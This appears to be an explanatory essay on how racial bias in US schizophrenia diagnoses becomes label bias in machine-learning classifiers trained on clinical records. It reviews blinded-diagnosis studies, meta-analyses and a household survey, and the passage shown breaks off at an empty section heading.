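# Learning from biased expert labels: racial bias in schizophrenia diagnoses and the models trained on them

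## Diagnoses as training labels

Label bias is a fault in the data a machine-learning model learns from. Such a model usually needs examples already labeled with the right answer, and for many tasks the only available labels are expert judgments, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan or a psychiatrist's diagnosis. If the experts tend to err in one direction for one group of people, the model is trained on those errors as if they were correct answers.

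Racial disparities in psychiatric diagnosis are unusually well studied in the United States. American clinicians diagnose schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white patients, and researchers have long suspected that some of the extra diagnoses are given to people who actually have a mood disorder. *Ethnicity and Diagnosis in Patients With Affective Disorders* (Strakowski, Keck and colleagues, 2003) cited ten earlier studies suggesting this.

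Developers who train a model on such diagnoses want it to predict the target, Y, which is whether a patient has the disorder (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). They train it on the label, L, which is the recorded judgment, here the diagnosis in the chart. People who build models often use "target" and "label" interchangeably, which does little harm as long as L and Y nearly always agree.

### Psychosis, mood and the order of exclusion

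Psychosis is a set of symptoms with many possible causes. *Understanding Psychosis*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes it as some loss of contact with reality, typically with delusions (false beliefs, such as that people on television are sending one special messages) and hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not). It often begins between the late teens and the mid-twenties. Schizophrenia can cause it, but so can bipolar disorder, severe depression, Parkinson's disease, certain prescription drugs and lack of sleep. Bipolar disorder and major depression are affective (mood) disorders, and they are the main alternatives to schizophrenia when a clinician tries to explain a psychotic episode.

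American psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia using the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The current edition requires at least two of five kinds of symptom over a month: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech, grossly disorganised or catatonic behaviour, and "negative" symptoms such as flattened emotion. At least one must be delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech. Signs of the illness must last at least six months, and the patient's work, relationships or self-care must have suffered. The clinician must also rule out drugs, other medical conditions and mood disorders. In this sense schizophrenia is a diagnosis of exclusion, as *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* (2018) describes it.

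Karl Jaspers, the German psychiatrist and philosopher, ranked schizophrenia above manic-depressive illness, so a patient with symptoms of both counted as schizophrenic. Kurt Schneider, of the same Heidelberg school, drew up a list of "first-rank symptoms" that he took as signs of schizophrenia, such as hearing voices that comment on one's behaviour or believing that someone else is inserting one's thoughts. These symptoms also occur in mania. Takiue (2025), in *How “mood‐incongruent psychosis” was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III*, cites a review by Pope and Lipinski which found classic "schizophrenic" symptoms in 20 to 50 per cent of well-validated cases of manic-depressive illness. In a passage quoted in the essay *Is schizophrenia disappearing*, Pope and Lipinski also warned that relying on such symptoms leads clinicians to overdiagnose schizophrenia and miss mania. In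 1980 the third edition of the DSM reversed Jaspers' order by making depressive and manic symptoms grounds for excluding schizophrenia. Takiue doubts that the review itself caused this change and gives more weight to an older American habit of putting depression first. If a good share of manic patients hear voices, clinicians cannot use the voices to tell schizophrenia from mania and need something else to go on.

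Psychiatrists distinguish schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder with psychotic features by the timing of symptoms. Suppose two patients arrive at a hospital on the same day, both manic and both hearing voices. One has only ever heard voices while manic or depressed, so the right diagnosis is bipolar disorder with psychotic features. The other goes on hearing voices for months after the mania lifts, and mood episodes have filled only a small part of the illness, so the right diagnosis is schizophrenia. Schizoaffective disorder falls in between and applies to a patient who has had at least two weeks of delusions or hallucinations without a mood episode, but whose mood episodes fill most of the illness. Nobody could tell these patients apart by their symptoms on the day of admission. *Empirical Support for DSM-IV Schizoaffective Disorder* calls the relative time course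 of psychotic and mood symptoms the critical distinction, but also notes that the criteria are ambiguous. The fourth edition of the DSM, which psychiatrists used to make many of the diagnoses in the research literature, allowed schizophrenia only if mood episodes had been "brief" relative to the whole illness. The fifth edition says "a minority" of its duration. Under either wording, the clinician has to reconstruct months or years of the patient's life from what the patient remembers, what relatives report and what earlier clinicians wrote down.

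Mistaking a mood disorder for schizophrenia can harm the patient. Mood disorders call for different treatment and usually have a better outlook, and antipsychotic drugs can cause diabetes and movement disorders.

Because the border is so hard to place, researchers also differ on which diagnoses to count. Strakowski and colleagues defined a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis as schizophrenia, schizophreniform disorder (a similar illness of shorter duration), delusional disorder or psychosis "not otherwise specified". They ran their analysis with and without patients who had a schizoaffective diagnosis.

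No laboratory test can settle these disputes. A psychiatrist who sat on the DSM's strategic committee until August 2026 wrote in Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026) that no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, except for the proteins used to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. This is partly because the biological changes are subtle, and partly because "schizophrenia" probably covers several illnesses that look alike but develop differently, so a single marker for all of them may not exist. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes including biomarkers in a later edition, but researchers have yet to validate the tests.

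*Diagnosing schizophrenia with routine blood tests* compares algorithms for detecting the disorder from ordinary blood results. According to its introduction, diagnosis "relies entirely on clinical assessment", so anyone who trains a model on blood tests must still get the labels from clinicians. It also follows that when Y records that a patient "has the disorder", this can only mean that the patient would meet the criteria if somebody with full knowledge of the case applied them correctly.

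### How a diagnosis reaches the record

Strakowski and colleagues compared three ways of diagnosing the same 195 psychotic patients at a Cincinnati hospital. The patient's own psychiatrist recorded the clinical diagnosis in the discharge summary after ordinary care. Trained interviewers made the structured-interview diagnosis using the SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM), which covers the criteria with set questions and scoring rules. For the consensus diagnosis, two psychiatrists read the interview transcript and medical records, from which editors had removed signs of the patient's race, and then had to agree. Strakowski and colleagues judged the other two diagnoses against this race-blinded consensus, reasoning that psychiatry has no objective marker to use instead.

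A structured interview helps interviewers remember what to ask, but it does much less to guide how they weigh the answers. One SCID item requires the interviewer to decide whether psychotic symptoms have occurred in the absence of "significant" mood symptoms, and the difficulty of applying the duration rule lies in judging what counts as significant. The Cincinnati interviews were also not independent of ordinary care, because the interviewers knew the working diagnosis on the ward.

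Estimates of how well the SCID performs vary widely. Studies usually report kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *Does method matter*, a study of patients on their first admission for psychosis, kappa between the SCID and the comparison diagnosis was 0.21, and the SCID missed 24 of the 44 patients with a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder. *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)*, a study of 245 psychiatric patients in Tehran, reports a kappa of 0.90 for the same group of disorders. Part of the gap is probably due to the patients, because telling schizophrenia from anxiety in a mixed clinic is easier than telling it from mania in people who are all psychotic for the first time. Part is due to the information available to interviewers. *Does method matter* cites earlier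 work in which SCID diagnoses improved significantly once interviewers could also read the medical records. Close agreement between clinicians also doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is stable over time. In the Tehran study, two interviewers agreed almost perfectly on schizophrenia-spectrum disorders (a coefficient of 0.986), but the agreement between a first and a repeat assessment was only 0.508.

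Consensus diagnosis also takes a lot of work, because every patient needs a long interview, a transcript, editors and two psychiatrists. Hospitals accumulate chart diagnoses simply by treating people. *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* used the records of 1,657 outpatients in New Jersey and took each patient's diagnosis from the primary code that the attending psychiatrist had entered in the electronic record. A developer who needs many thousands of examples will nearly always end up using chart diagnoses like these.

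### What a classifier fits

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here patients with and without schizophrenia. For each past patient, the developer has the label L and a list of features x, which might include age, recorded symptoms, medication and phrases from the notes. The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns x into a probability q. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results to get a score s, and computes q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

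Training means finding good weights. The software starts with arbitrary weights, computes q for every patient and gives each answer a penalty of −log q if the chart records schizophrenia and −log(1 − q) if it does not. The penalty is large when a confident answer contradicts the chart. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this process many times. Neural networks have far more weights and a more complicated formula, but developers commonly train them as classifiers with the same penalty.

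It is worth working out where this process ends up. Take all patients with the same features, and suppose that clinicians have given a share r of them the diagnosis. If the model assigns these patients the probability q, its average penalty is

−r log q − (1 − r) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression is −r/q + (1 − r)/(1 − q), which equals zero exactly when q = r. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the model predicts the share of such patients whom clinicians labelled as schizophrenic. Y does not enter the calculation. Suppose clinicians diagnosed 40 out of 100 similar patients and only 30 of them have the disorder. A model that predicts the true figure, 0.30, gets an average penalty of 0.696, while one that predicts 0.40 gets 0.673, so training moves the weights towards predicting 0.40. More records of the same kind only bring the model's estimate closer to 0.40. Testing the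 model on new patients will not reveal the error if the developer checks its predictions against the diagnoses in those patients' charts.

### Two error rates and an ambiguity

How much L differs from Y in a group g depends on three numbers. The invented counts below describe 1,000 psychotic patients from one group.

| | Recorded as having schizophrenia (L = 1) | Recorded as not having it (L = 0) | Total |
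|---|---|---|---|
| Has schizophrenia (Y = 1) | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Does not have it (Y = 0) | 35 | 665 | 700 |

The true rate, p_g, is the share of the group that has the disorder whatever the records say: 300 of 1,000, or 0.30. The false-negative label rate, b_g, is the share of people with the disorder whom clinicians record as not having it, 30 of 300, or 0.10. The false-positive label rate, a_g, is the share of people without the disorder whom clinicians record as having it, 35 of 700, or 0.05. (It is not the share of diagnoses that are wrong, which is 35 of 305, or about 11 per cent.) The three combine into the rate that shows up in the records:

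recorded rate = p_g(1 − b_g) + (1 − p_g)a_g.

Here that comes to 0.305. A hospital's database contains only the column totals, 305 patients with a diagnosis and 695 without one, and doesn't show the split inside each column.

A second group of 1,000 patients has the same true rate and the same b_g, but its a_g is 0.20. Clinicians record schizophrenia in 140 people who do not have it, which raises the total number of recorded diagnoses to 410. Researchers often express such a difference between groups as an odds ratio. A group's odds are the number of people with an outcome divided by the number without it, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The odds ratio for recorded schizophrenia is (410/590) ÷ (305/695), or 1.58, although the odds ratio for the disorder itself is 1.

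Among the New Jersey patients whose chart diagnosis was schizophrenia, a questionnaire flagged moderately severe or severe depression in 8 of the 43 African Americans and 2 of the 80 white patients, an odds ratio of 8.9, or 8.2 after adjusting for age and sex. This difference may be a sign of mood disorders misdiagnosed as schizophrenia, but it rests on only ten patients with high scores. Only about half to two-thirds of people who score that high turn out to have major depression, and the records did not show how long the mood symptoms had lasted compared with the psychotic ones.

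Researchers report a confidence interval with an odds ratio because small numbers make the estimate imprecise. A 95 per cent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When Strakowski and colleagues compared how often interviewers had noted first-rank symptoms in African American men and in the other patients, the adjusted odds ratio was 3.07, with an interval from 0.73 to 12.82. The data are therefore consistent with both no difference and a twelvefold difference in the odds.

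Suppose a developer trains a model on both of the invented groups, whose recorded rates of schizophrenia are 30.5 per cent and 41 per cent. If the features reveal group membership, even indirectly, the model can fit that gap, and its predictions will run higher for the second group although the two are equally ill. The database would contain the same totals if clinicians were equally accurate with everyone, with a_g at 0.05 and b_g at 0.10 in both groups, and about 424 people in the second group really had schizophrenia. Clinicians would again record about 410 diagnoses in that group, but a higher prediction for it would now be correct. The developer therefore cannot tell from the totals alone whether a_g differs between the groups, and would need evidence from outside the chart to find out.

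## The racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses and the studies that concealed patients' race

Researchers have looked for such outside evidence since the early 1970s, mostly by diagnosing the same patients a second time. Simon and colleagues did this early on with 192 hospital patients. According to MDedge's *How to avoid ethnic bias when diagnosing schizophrenia*, clinicians had diagnosed schizophrenia in all of the Black patients and 85 per cent of the white patients. When the researchers used a structured interview, only 40 per cent of the Black patients and 50 per cent of the white patients met the criteria. So clinicians had overdiagnosed schizophrenia in both groups, and the second round of diagnoses reversed the gap. But the interviewers could see which patients were Black, so a sceptic could attribute the result to the researchers' attitudes as easily as to the clinicians'. Strakowski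 and colleagues believed their 2003 study was the first to remove this doubt by hiding patients' race from the people who made the reference diagnosis.

### Metzl's history of the diagnosis

In 1969 a review by the US National Institute of Mental Health put the rate of schizophrenia 65 per cent higher in Black Americans than in white Americans, according to *The Protest Psychosis & the Future of Equity & Diversity Efforts* (Metzl, 2023). Jonathan Metzl, a psychiatrist and sociologist, argues that the diagnosis used to be associated with a different kind of patient. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who coined the word "schizophrenia", linked the illness to indifference and creativity, not violence. From the 1920s to the 1940s, American writers applied the term to eccentric white poets and overburdened white housewives, and until the 1950s clinicians diagnosed the illness disproportionately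 in white women.

Metzl places the change in the 1960s, as hospitals desegregated their wards and new community clinics brought psychiatrists into contact with many more Black patients. In 1968 the second edition of the DSM described the attitude of a patient with paranoid schizophrenia as "frequently hostile and aggressive". The same year the psychiatrists Walter Bromberg and Franck Simon published an article on a "protest psychosis", in which the rhetoric of Black Power supposedly drove Black men to violent delusions. Metzl and two colleagues later coded a sample of articles on schizophrenia published in psychiatric journals from 1949 to 1980. Articles about schizophrenia in general mostly described passive, withdrawn patients, while those about Black patients emphasised aggression and routinely linked it to crime.

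This is good evidence of what psychiatrists were reading while they learned to recognise the illness, but it can't show how many patients they misdiagnosed. Neither can the hospital charts behind Metzl's book. *In Medical Records, a Story of the Racialization of Schizophrenia* (Metzl, 2010) describes how Metzl and an assistant catalogued the charts of nearly 600 randomly selected patients admitted to Ionia State Hospital for the Criminally Insane, in Michigan, between the late 1920s and the early 1970s. In the later years the hospital held many men from Detroit. Eight in ten of these men's charts carried the word "negro", and paranoid schizophrenia was by far their most common diagnosis. But over the same period the hospital closed its women's ward and released most of its patients, while legal loopholes let it keep those officials considered too dangerous. Because the mix of patients changed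 along with the diagnosis, nobody can use the charts to separate the two changes.

Metzl thinks misdiagnosis by prejudiced doctors is only part of the explanation. He believes the idea of schizophrenia had changed, so that even well-meaning clinicians saw it more readily in Black men. If he is right, clinicians share the error, and a developer can't expect it to cancel out when a database pools diagnoses from many clinicians.

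### The size of the gap

Metzl cites a 2014 review in which Black patients received diagnoses of psychotic disorders at three to four times the white rate. More recent estimates are lower. Olbert, Nagendra and Buck (2018), in *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis*, combined 55 American studies and found an odds ratio of 2.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.59 to 3.66. Unless a diagnosis is rare, an odds ratio of this size is noticeably larger than the ratio of the two groups' rates. If 20 per cent of a hospital's white patients receive the diagnosis, an odds ratio of 2.42 means that about 38 per cent of its Black patients do, slightly less than twice the white rate.

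The odds ratio was 2.43 in the 41 of the 55 studies that used unstructured assessments. In the other 14, which used structured assessments, it was 1.77, with an interval from 1.31 to 2.38. In the same imaginary hospital, going from the first odds ratio to the second would lower the figure for Black patients from about 38 to 31 per cent, but the difference between the two ratios was not statistically significant. Olbert and colleagues calculated how large an effect the available studies could have detected, and concluded that structured assessments may narrow the gap slightly but do not close it.

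The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies covered different patients in different places, and the "structured" category included semi-structured interviews and symptom checklists, according to *The weaponization of medicine*. Interviewers using a structured method can also still see the patient's race. So 1.77 isn't a reliable estimate of the real difference in illness with the bias removed.

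Olbert and colleagues also found wider gaps in studies with younger patients and in studies with a larger share of white patients. Age may matter because younger patients have shorter histories, so clinicians have less evidence for judging whether psychosis has outlasted the mood episodes.

In 2024, van der Ven, Olino and colleagues pooled 19 estimates in *Ethnoracial Risk Variation Across the Psychosis Continuum in the US* and found an odds ratio of 2.07 (interval 1.64 to 2.61). The odds ratio was 2.22 for inpatients and 1.86 for outpatient and mixed samples, but the intervals overlap widely. Most of the studies of psychotic disorders they reviewed relied on hospital records or databases of clinical diagnoses. Seven studies compared Black and white people using research instruments, and all found more schizophrenia among the Black participants. Van der Ven and colleagues doubt that diagnostic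 bias is the whole explanation, partly because surveys outside clinics also find more psychotic experiences among Black Americans.

Estimates in this meta-analysis ranged from slightly lower odds of schizophrenia in Black people to about five times the odds. The I² statistic, which is roughly the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error can't explain, was 97.9 per cent. Van der Ven and colleagues also had to pool unadjusted figures, which include the effect of any differences in age, sex or income between the groups. A developer therefore can't assume that the gap in a particular hospital's records is close to 2.07 or 2.42. Neither team had a reference diagnosis for the patients it counted, so neither could work out how many of the diagnoses were wrong.

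### The Cincinnati study

In an earlier study of 136 patients in their first psychotic episode, Strakowski's group had found that structured interviews picked up mood symptoms that clinicians had not recorded, and that this happened more often with Black patients. The group suspected that first-rank symptoms, such as voices commenting on the patient's behaviour, were the cause. Several studies had reported these symptoms more often in Black patients, and a clinician who hears about them might settle on schizophrenia and stop asking about mood. The group designed the 2003 study to test this idea, and predicted that the problem would affect Black men in particular.

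The University of Cincinnati Hospital admitted more than 1,500 psychotic patients a year, far more than the researchers could study, so they aimed to recruit about one a week between January 1998 and May 2001. Every Monday they approached the most recently admitted patient who seemed eligible, and worked backwards through the week's admissions until someone agreed to take part. Patients had to be between 18 and 45 and have at least one psychotic symptom that did not appear to come from drugs, alcohol or a medical illness. They also had to be well enough to give informed consent, so the sample probably leaves out some of the sickest patients.

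To prepare for the race-blinded consensus diagnosis, the interviewers taped every structured interview and added a spoken description of the patient's behavior, since the experts would never see the patient. Two investigators, one Black and one white, then edited the transcript. They removed references to race and rewrote the language to sound roughly like a Midwestern newscaster's. The team also deleted names and addresses from copies of the medical records. The experts were four psychiatrists: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. The team randomly assigned two experts to each patient. Each expert completed the interview schedule from the edited documents before the pair discussed the case.

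To check the blinding, the researchers asked each expert to guess the patient's race. The experts identified Black patients correctly between 46 and 52 per cent of the time, and the two experts on a case made the same guess 58 per cent of the time. Neither result was significantly different from chance. However, disorganised speech is a symptom of schizophrenia, so the editing may have removed some of the evidence if it tidied up patients' language.

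The experts agreed that 79 of the 195 patients had an affective disorder, which was bipolar disorder in 67 cases. As far as the study could establish, none of these 79 people had schizophrenia (Y = 0), so every schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis among them counts as a false positive. The table gives the ward psychiatrists' and structured interviewers' diagnoses.

| Diagnosis received | Black men (17) | Black women (22) | White men (25) | White women (15) |
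|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward psychiatrist: schizophrenia-spectrum | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ward psychiatrist: schizoaffective | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Structured interviewer: schizophrenia-spectrum | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Structured interviewer: schizoaffective | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ward psychiatrists gave a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis to 4 of the 17 Black men (24 per cent) and 3 of the 62 other patients (5 per cent). With schizoaffective disorder included, the figures are 8 of 17 (47 per cent) and 9 of 62 (15 per cent). Trained interviewers using structured interviews also gave the Black men a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis more often, at 29 per cent compared with 6 per cent of the others. With schizoaffective disorder included, those figures are 47 and 13 per cent. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, parents' jobs and past drug problems.

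The table shows no such excess among Black women. Ward psychiatrists gave one of the two diagnoses to 2 of the 22, a smaller share than among white men or white women. With men and women combined, the totals are 10 of 39 Black patients and 7 of 40 white patients, a difference that chance could easily produce. A developer who wants error rates for Black and white patients in general can't use the figures for Black men. Those figures are also very imprecise. A count of 4 in 17 is compatible with a false-positive label rate between about 7 and 50 per cent, and a count of 3 in 62 with a rate between about 1 and 13 per cent.

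The results did not support the researchers' explanation that first-rank symptoms accounted for the gap in diagnoses. The interviewers noted these symptoms more often in Black men than in white men (76 against 36 per cent), but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment. The blinded experts, who worked from the same interviews, found no significant difference between the groups. Adding first-rank symptoms to the statistical model barely changed the gap in diagnoses. The four groups also had similar scores for mania, depression and psychosis.

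Strakowski and colleagues then checked the interview schedules to see where interviewers and experts had disagreed. The interviewers had scored the criteria for mania and depression in much the same way whether or not they diagnosed schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. They disagreed with the experts over the item, described earlier, on whether the patient had been psychotic in the absence of "significant" mood symptoms. Interviewers answered yes in 47 per cent of cases and experts in 15 per cent. Interviewers answered yes for all eight Black men to whom they gave a schizophrenia-spectrum or schizoaffective diagnosis. They also recorded periods of recovery in only 24 per cent of the Black men, against 50 per cent of the other patients. The experts, who had the same medical records, recorded such periods in 59 per cent of the Black men and 65 per cent of the others.

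So the interviewers had noticed the Black men's mood symptoms but gave them less weight, and thought the psychosis more constant. This would explain why a structured interview helps so little, since it still leaves the weighing of symptoms to the interviewer. Strakowski and colleagues call the finding preliminary because they looked for it only after their main hypothesis had failed. Some of the disagreement also results from the study's design. The experts had diagnosed an affective disorder in all 79 patients, and they could hardly have given the eight Black men that diagnosis if they had agreed with the interviewers on this item.

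### Whether the blinded experts were right

All of this depends on the experts being right, and they had never met the patients. A sign of schizophrenia that was visible in person, such as a blank face, might have been missing from the written records. Strakowski and colleagues reply that the ward psychiatrists and the interviewers, who had both met the patients, often diagnosed schizophrenia in different Black men, with agreement of 57 per cent. If the patients had shown such a sign, the two should have picked the same men. The researchers add that symptoms hardly differed between the groups, and that the experts had nearly all the same information, including the description of the patient's behaviour.

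The point about agreement is weaker than it looks because diagnosis at this border is unreliable. Two clinicians who had both noticed a genuine sign could still disagree fairly often. The point about symptoms is stronger. Interviewers who had seen the patients in person rated their negative symptoms, which include flattened emotion, and the four groups' average scores were almost identical.

The experts must also have made some mistakes, and a few of their 79 affective patients probably had schizophrenia. If schizophrenia was more common among the Black men at the hospital, more of these hidden cases would be Black men, and the study would count the clinicians' correct diagnoses as errors. In *Ethnicity and first-rank symptoms in patients with psychosis* (2004), Lesley Arnold, one of the four experts, and her colleagues used the same kind of blinded consensus on Black and white patients with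 psychosis in general. The experts did not find a higher rate of schizophrenia in Black men, which makes this problem less serious, although a sample from one hospital could miss a modest difference. They did rate first-rank symptoms higher in Black men than in other patients, so some difference in symptoms remains even when the raters don't know the patient's race.

Strakowski and colleagues do not recommend blinding in ordinary practice, because they think an accurate diagnosis requires knowing the patient's culture. That view fits a little awkwardly with their study, which uses diagnoses made without cultural information as the standard. Still, an expert who knows nothing of a patient's background seems more likely to mistake an unfamiliar belief for a delusion than to overlook a real delusion. Such errors would have led the experts to diagnose schizophrenia in more Black patients, and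 so to agree with the clinicians more often.

Even if we accept the experts' diagnoses, the 2003 results cover only one kind of mistake. Strakowski and colleagues did not report how often clinicians recorded a mood disorder in patients the experts diagnosed with schizophrenia, so we cannot estimate the false-negative label rate, b_g, for either race from their results.

### The six-site study

Strakowski, Gara, Vega and colleagues followed with a much larger study, *Influence of patient race and ethnicity on clinical assessment* (2012), of 610 inpatients and outpatients at six academic medical centres (241 Black, 220 white and 149 Latino). According to Healio's *Schizophrenia diagnoses confounded by race* (2012), the team selected people with significant mood symptoms, and trained interviewers at each site gave them a standard research interview. Editors in Cincinnati then deleted names,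 places and any wording that might reveal ethnicity, and two blinded experts agreed on a diagnosis.

Gara and colleagues studied the ordinary clinical diagnosis, made by people who knew the patient's race. They used logistic regression to compare patients of different races, adjusting for age, sex, income, education, site and the blinded experts' judgment of whether the patient had a serious affective disorder. The odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis were 2.7 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (interval 1.5 to 5.1), and 2.5 times as high under a broader definition of schizophrenia. More than half of the Black patients were women, so this result covers a wider group than the Black men of the Cincinnati study. Latino patients showed no such excess, so a general difficulty in diagnosing people from minorities is unlikely to explain the result.

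Psychiatric News' *Race Affects Diagnosis of Schizophrenia* (2012) reported that researchers "blinded as to patients' race" had found more schizophrenia in Black patients. This gets the design backwards. The error matters because if experts who did not know the patients' race had diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black patients, that would be evidence of a real difference in illness.

The study found one difference that could be real. Black and white patients were about equally manic and depressed, but the Black patients had more severe psychosis. According to *A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses*, they had higher ratings for hallucinations and delusions, though not for bizarre behaviour. Gara and colleagues took the overall pattern to mean that clinicians overvalue psychotic symptoms in Black patients. Alternatively, some of the Black patients may have been closer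 to schizophrenia to begin with. The analysis included the experts' verdict on mood disorder, but patients with the same verdict can still differ in how psychotic they are.

The diagnostic rules support Gara and colleagues on this point, because they distinguish the two disorders by the timing of psychosis, not its severity. But the result means that one can't attribute all of the 2.7 to the effect of race on the clinician's judgment. Some clinicians may have been reacting to worse hallucinations, and might have made the same mistake with an equally psychotic white patient. This makes little practical difference for a model trained on the diagnoses, since Black patients would still get the wrong label more often.

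The odds ratio also comes from a deliberately narrow group. According to the grant abstract on Grantome, the team set out to test whether clinicians overemphasise psychotic symptoms at the expense of mood symptoms in Black patients. For this it needed patients with mood disorders, who are the most open to this mistake. The excess could well be smaller among psychotic patients with few mood symptoms. Very different error rates can also produce the same odds ratio. False-positive label rates of 5 and 12.4 per cent give an odds ratio of about 2.7, and so do rates of 20 and 40 per cent.

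### A clinic without a gap

In the New Jersey study, Gara's group compared patients' chart diagnoses with their scores on a depression questionnaire instead of obtaining a second diagnosis. The clinics had joined a federally funded programme that required them to give the questionnaire to new patients whatever their diagnosis, and neither patients nor clinicians knew that anyone would study the results. The researchers raised the usual cut-off from 10 points to 15, because low motivation and loss of pleasure add to the score and schizophrenia can cause both. The questionnaire still flagged eight Black patients with a chart diagnosis of schizophrenia and only two white ones. Among patients with a schizoaffective diagnosis, it flagged 13 per cent of the Black patients and 10 per cent of the white ones, which is not a significant difference. The researchers attribute this to clinicians having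 already considered the patient's mood when they choose this diagnosis.

The paper's counts also show almost no racial gap in schizophrenia diagnoses at these clinics. Psychiatrists had diagnosed it in 43 of 599 Black patients (7.2 per cent) and 80 of 1,058 white patients (7.6 per cent). With schizoaffective disorder included, the figures are 20.5 and 18.1 per cent. A developer who checked these records for bias by comparing diagnosis rates would have found almost none, yet the diagnoses may still be less accurate for Black patients. For example, if a smaller share of the Black patients really had schizophrenia, a higher false-positive rate could have raised their diagnosis rate to that of white patients.

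Even if all eight high-scoring Black patients were misdiagnosed, this would give only the share of diagnoses that were wrong. To estimate the false-positive label rate, a_g, the researchers would also have needed to know how many of the clinics' other patients did not have schizophrenia, and the charts were their only evidence.

*A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses* considers other explanations for the difference in scores. One is that Black and white patients answer the questionnaire differently. The paper's counts give little sign of this in general, since the questionnaire flagged 34 per cent of Black patients and 30 per cent of white patients with a mood disorder diagnosis, but people with psychosis could be an exception. Another is that the eight Black patients had both schizophrenia and depression. The researchers knew of no evidence that this combination is more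 common in Black patients, but they could not rule it out without knowing when the symptoms occurred.

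## How much of the gap is diagnostic error

The argument that misdiagnosis explains the whole racial gap is that schizophrenia is equally common in Black and white Americans, but clinicians record it more often in Black Americans, so the difference between the recorded rates must be diagnostic error.

The second premise is safe to assume for the United States as a whole, although a particular database may contain no gap, as in the New Jersey clinics. The inference is mostly sound. If two groups have the same true rate but different recorded rates, at least one error rate must differ between them, because equal error rates would produce equal recorded rates. The argument doesn't establish which one differs. Clinicians could be giving the diagnosis to too many Black patients or missing it in too many white patients.

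That leaves the first premise, which is ambiguous. "Equally common" could mean in the whole population or only among hospital patients, and either could be true without the other. The blinded experts in Cincinnati found no higher rate of schizophrenia in Black men than in other psychotic patients, which is evidence that it is equally common among psychotic inpatients. But if Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to develop every kind of psychosis, schizophrenia would make up the same share of psychotic patients in both groups and still be twice as common in the Black population. To test the premise for the whole population, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on who reaches a hospital.

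### A survey of households

*Neighborhood social vulnerability and racial disparities in schizophrenia spectrum disorder prevalence* (Anglin, Olfson and colleagues, 2025) used such a sample. Clinicians used the SCID to interview 4,764 adults under 66 from households across the United States. The study counted schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and schizophreniform disorder together as the schizophrenia spectrum. The table compares Black and multiracial adults with white adults, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

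| | Black, disorder | Black, psychotic symptoms | Multiracial, disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share affected (white share) | 4.1% (1.2%) | 9.3% (4.9%) | 5.6% (1.2%) |
| Odds ratio, adjusted for age and sex | 3.49 (1.37–8.91) | 2.04 (1.15–3.63) | 4.59 (1.53–13.76) |
| Also adjusted for neighbourhood | 2.49 (0.63–9.90) | 1.69 (0.83–3.44) | 3.95 (1.30–12.00) |

If these diagnoses are right, the disorder is about three times as common in Black adults, and the first premise is false. The patients' own psychiatrists did not make these diagnoses, and the interviewers had no medical records to copy from. But the intervals are wide, and the odds ratio of 3.49 is compatible with either a modest or a very large difference.

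The survey also reached only a small part of its intended sample. *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study* (Ringeisen, Edlund and colleagues, 2023) reports that 17.4 per cent of the households completed an initial list of their members. Of the adults selected from those lists, 67.4 per cent completed a screening questionnaire, and 31.2 per cent of those selected after screening completed the clinical interview. The product of these rates is just under 4 per cent. Statisticians can weight the answers so that the sample resembles the country in known respects, but they can't tell whether ill people in one group were more willing to take part than ill people in the other. The household sample also leaves out people in prisons, homeless shelters and psychiatric hospitals. If seriously ill Black people are more likely than seriously ill white people to be in such places, the household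 figures understate the gap.

A sceptic can also reply that the interviewers knew each person's race. In the *Mental and Substance Use Disorders Prevalence Study*, two-thirds of the household interviews took place by video and the rest by telephone (Guyer, Ringeisen and colleagues, 2024). The household interviewers could have made the same mistake as the SCID interviewers in Cincinnati, who overdiagnosed schizophrenia in Black men with mood disorders.

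The survey's supervisors watched recordings of 10 per cent of the interviews and found major problems in 4 per cent of those. When all the interviewers scored the same recording, they agreed on the diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time. These checks will catch an interviewer who departs from the common standard but miss a bias that everyone shares, because supervisors who also gave a Black respondent's mood symptoms too little weight would approve the diagnosis.

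The interview itself was weakest where the Cincinnati interviewers had made mistakes. To save time, the survey used a version of the SCID that covered schizophrenia-spectrum disorders over the whole lifetime but major depressive episodes only in the past year. Interviewers still had to distinguish schizophrenia-spectrum disorders from mood disorders. For someone who was psychotic ten years ago, that meant finding out whether they were also severely depressed at the time, and the shortened interview gave interviewers less information about this.

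*Race and risk of schizophrenia in a US birth cohort* (2007) compared the children of women who had enrolled during pregnancy at a single health provider in Alameda County, California. Van der Ven and colleagues report that the Black children were more than twice as likely as the white children to receive a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. Following people from before birth avoids selecting them by hospital admission, but it does not show whether their diagnoses were correct.

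### What the neighbourhood adjustment means

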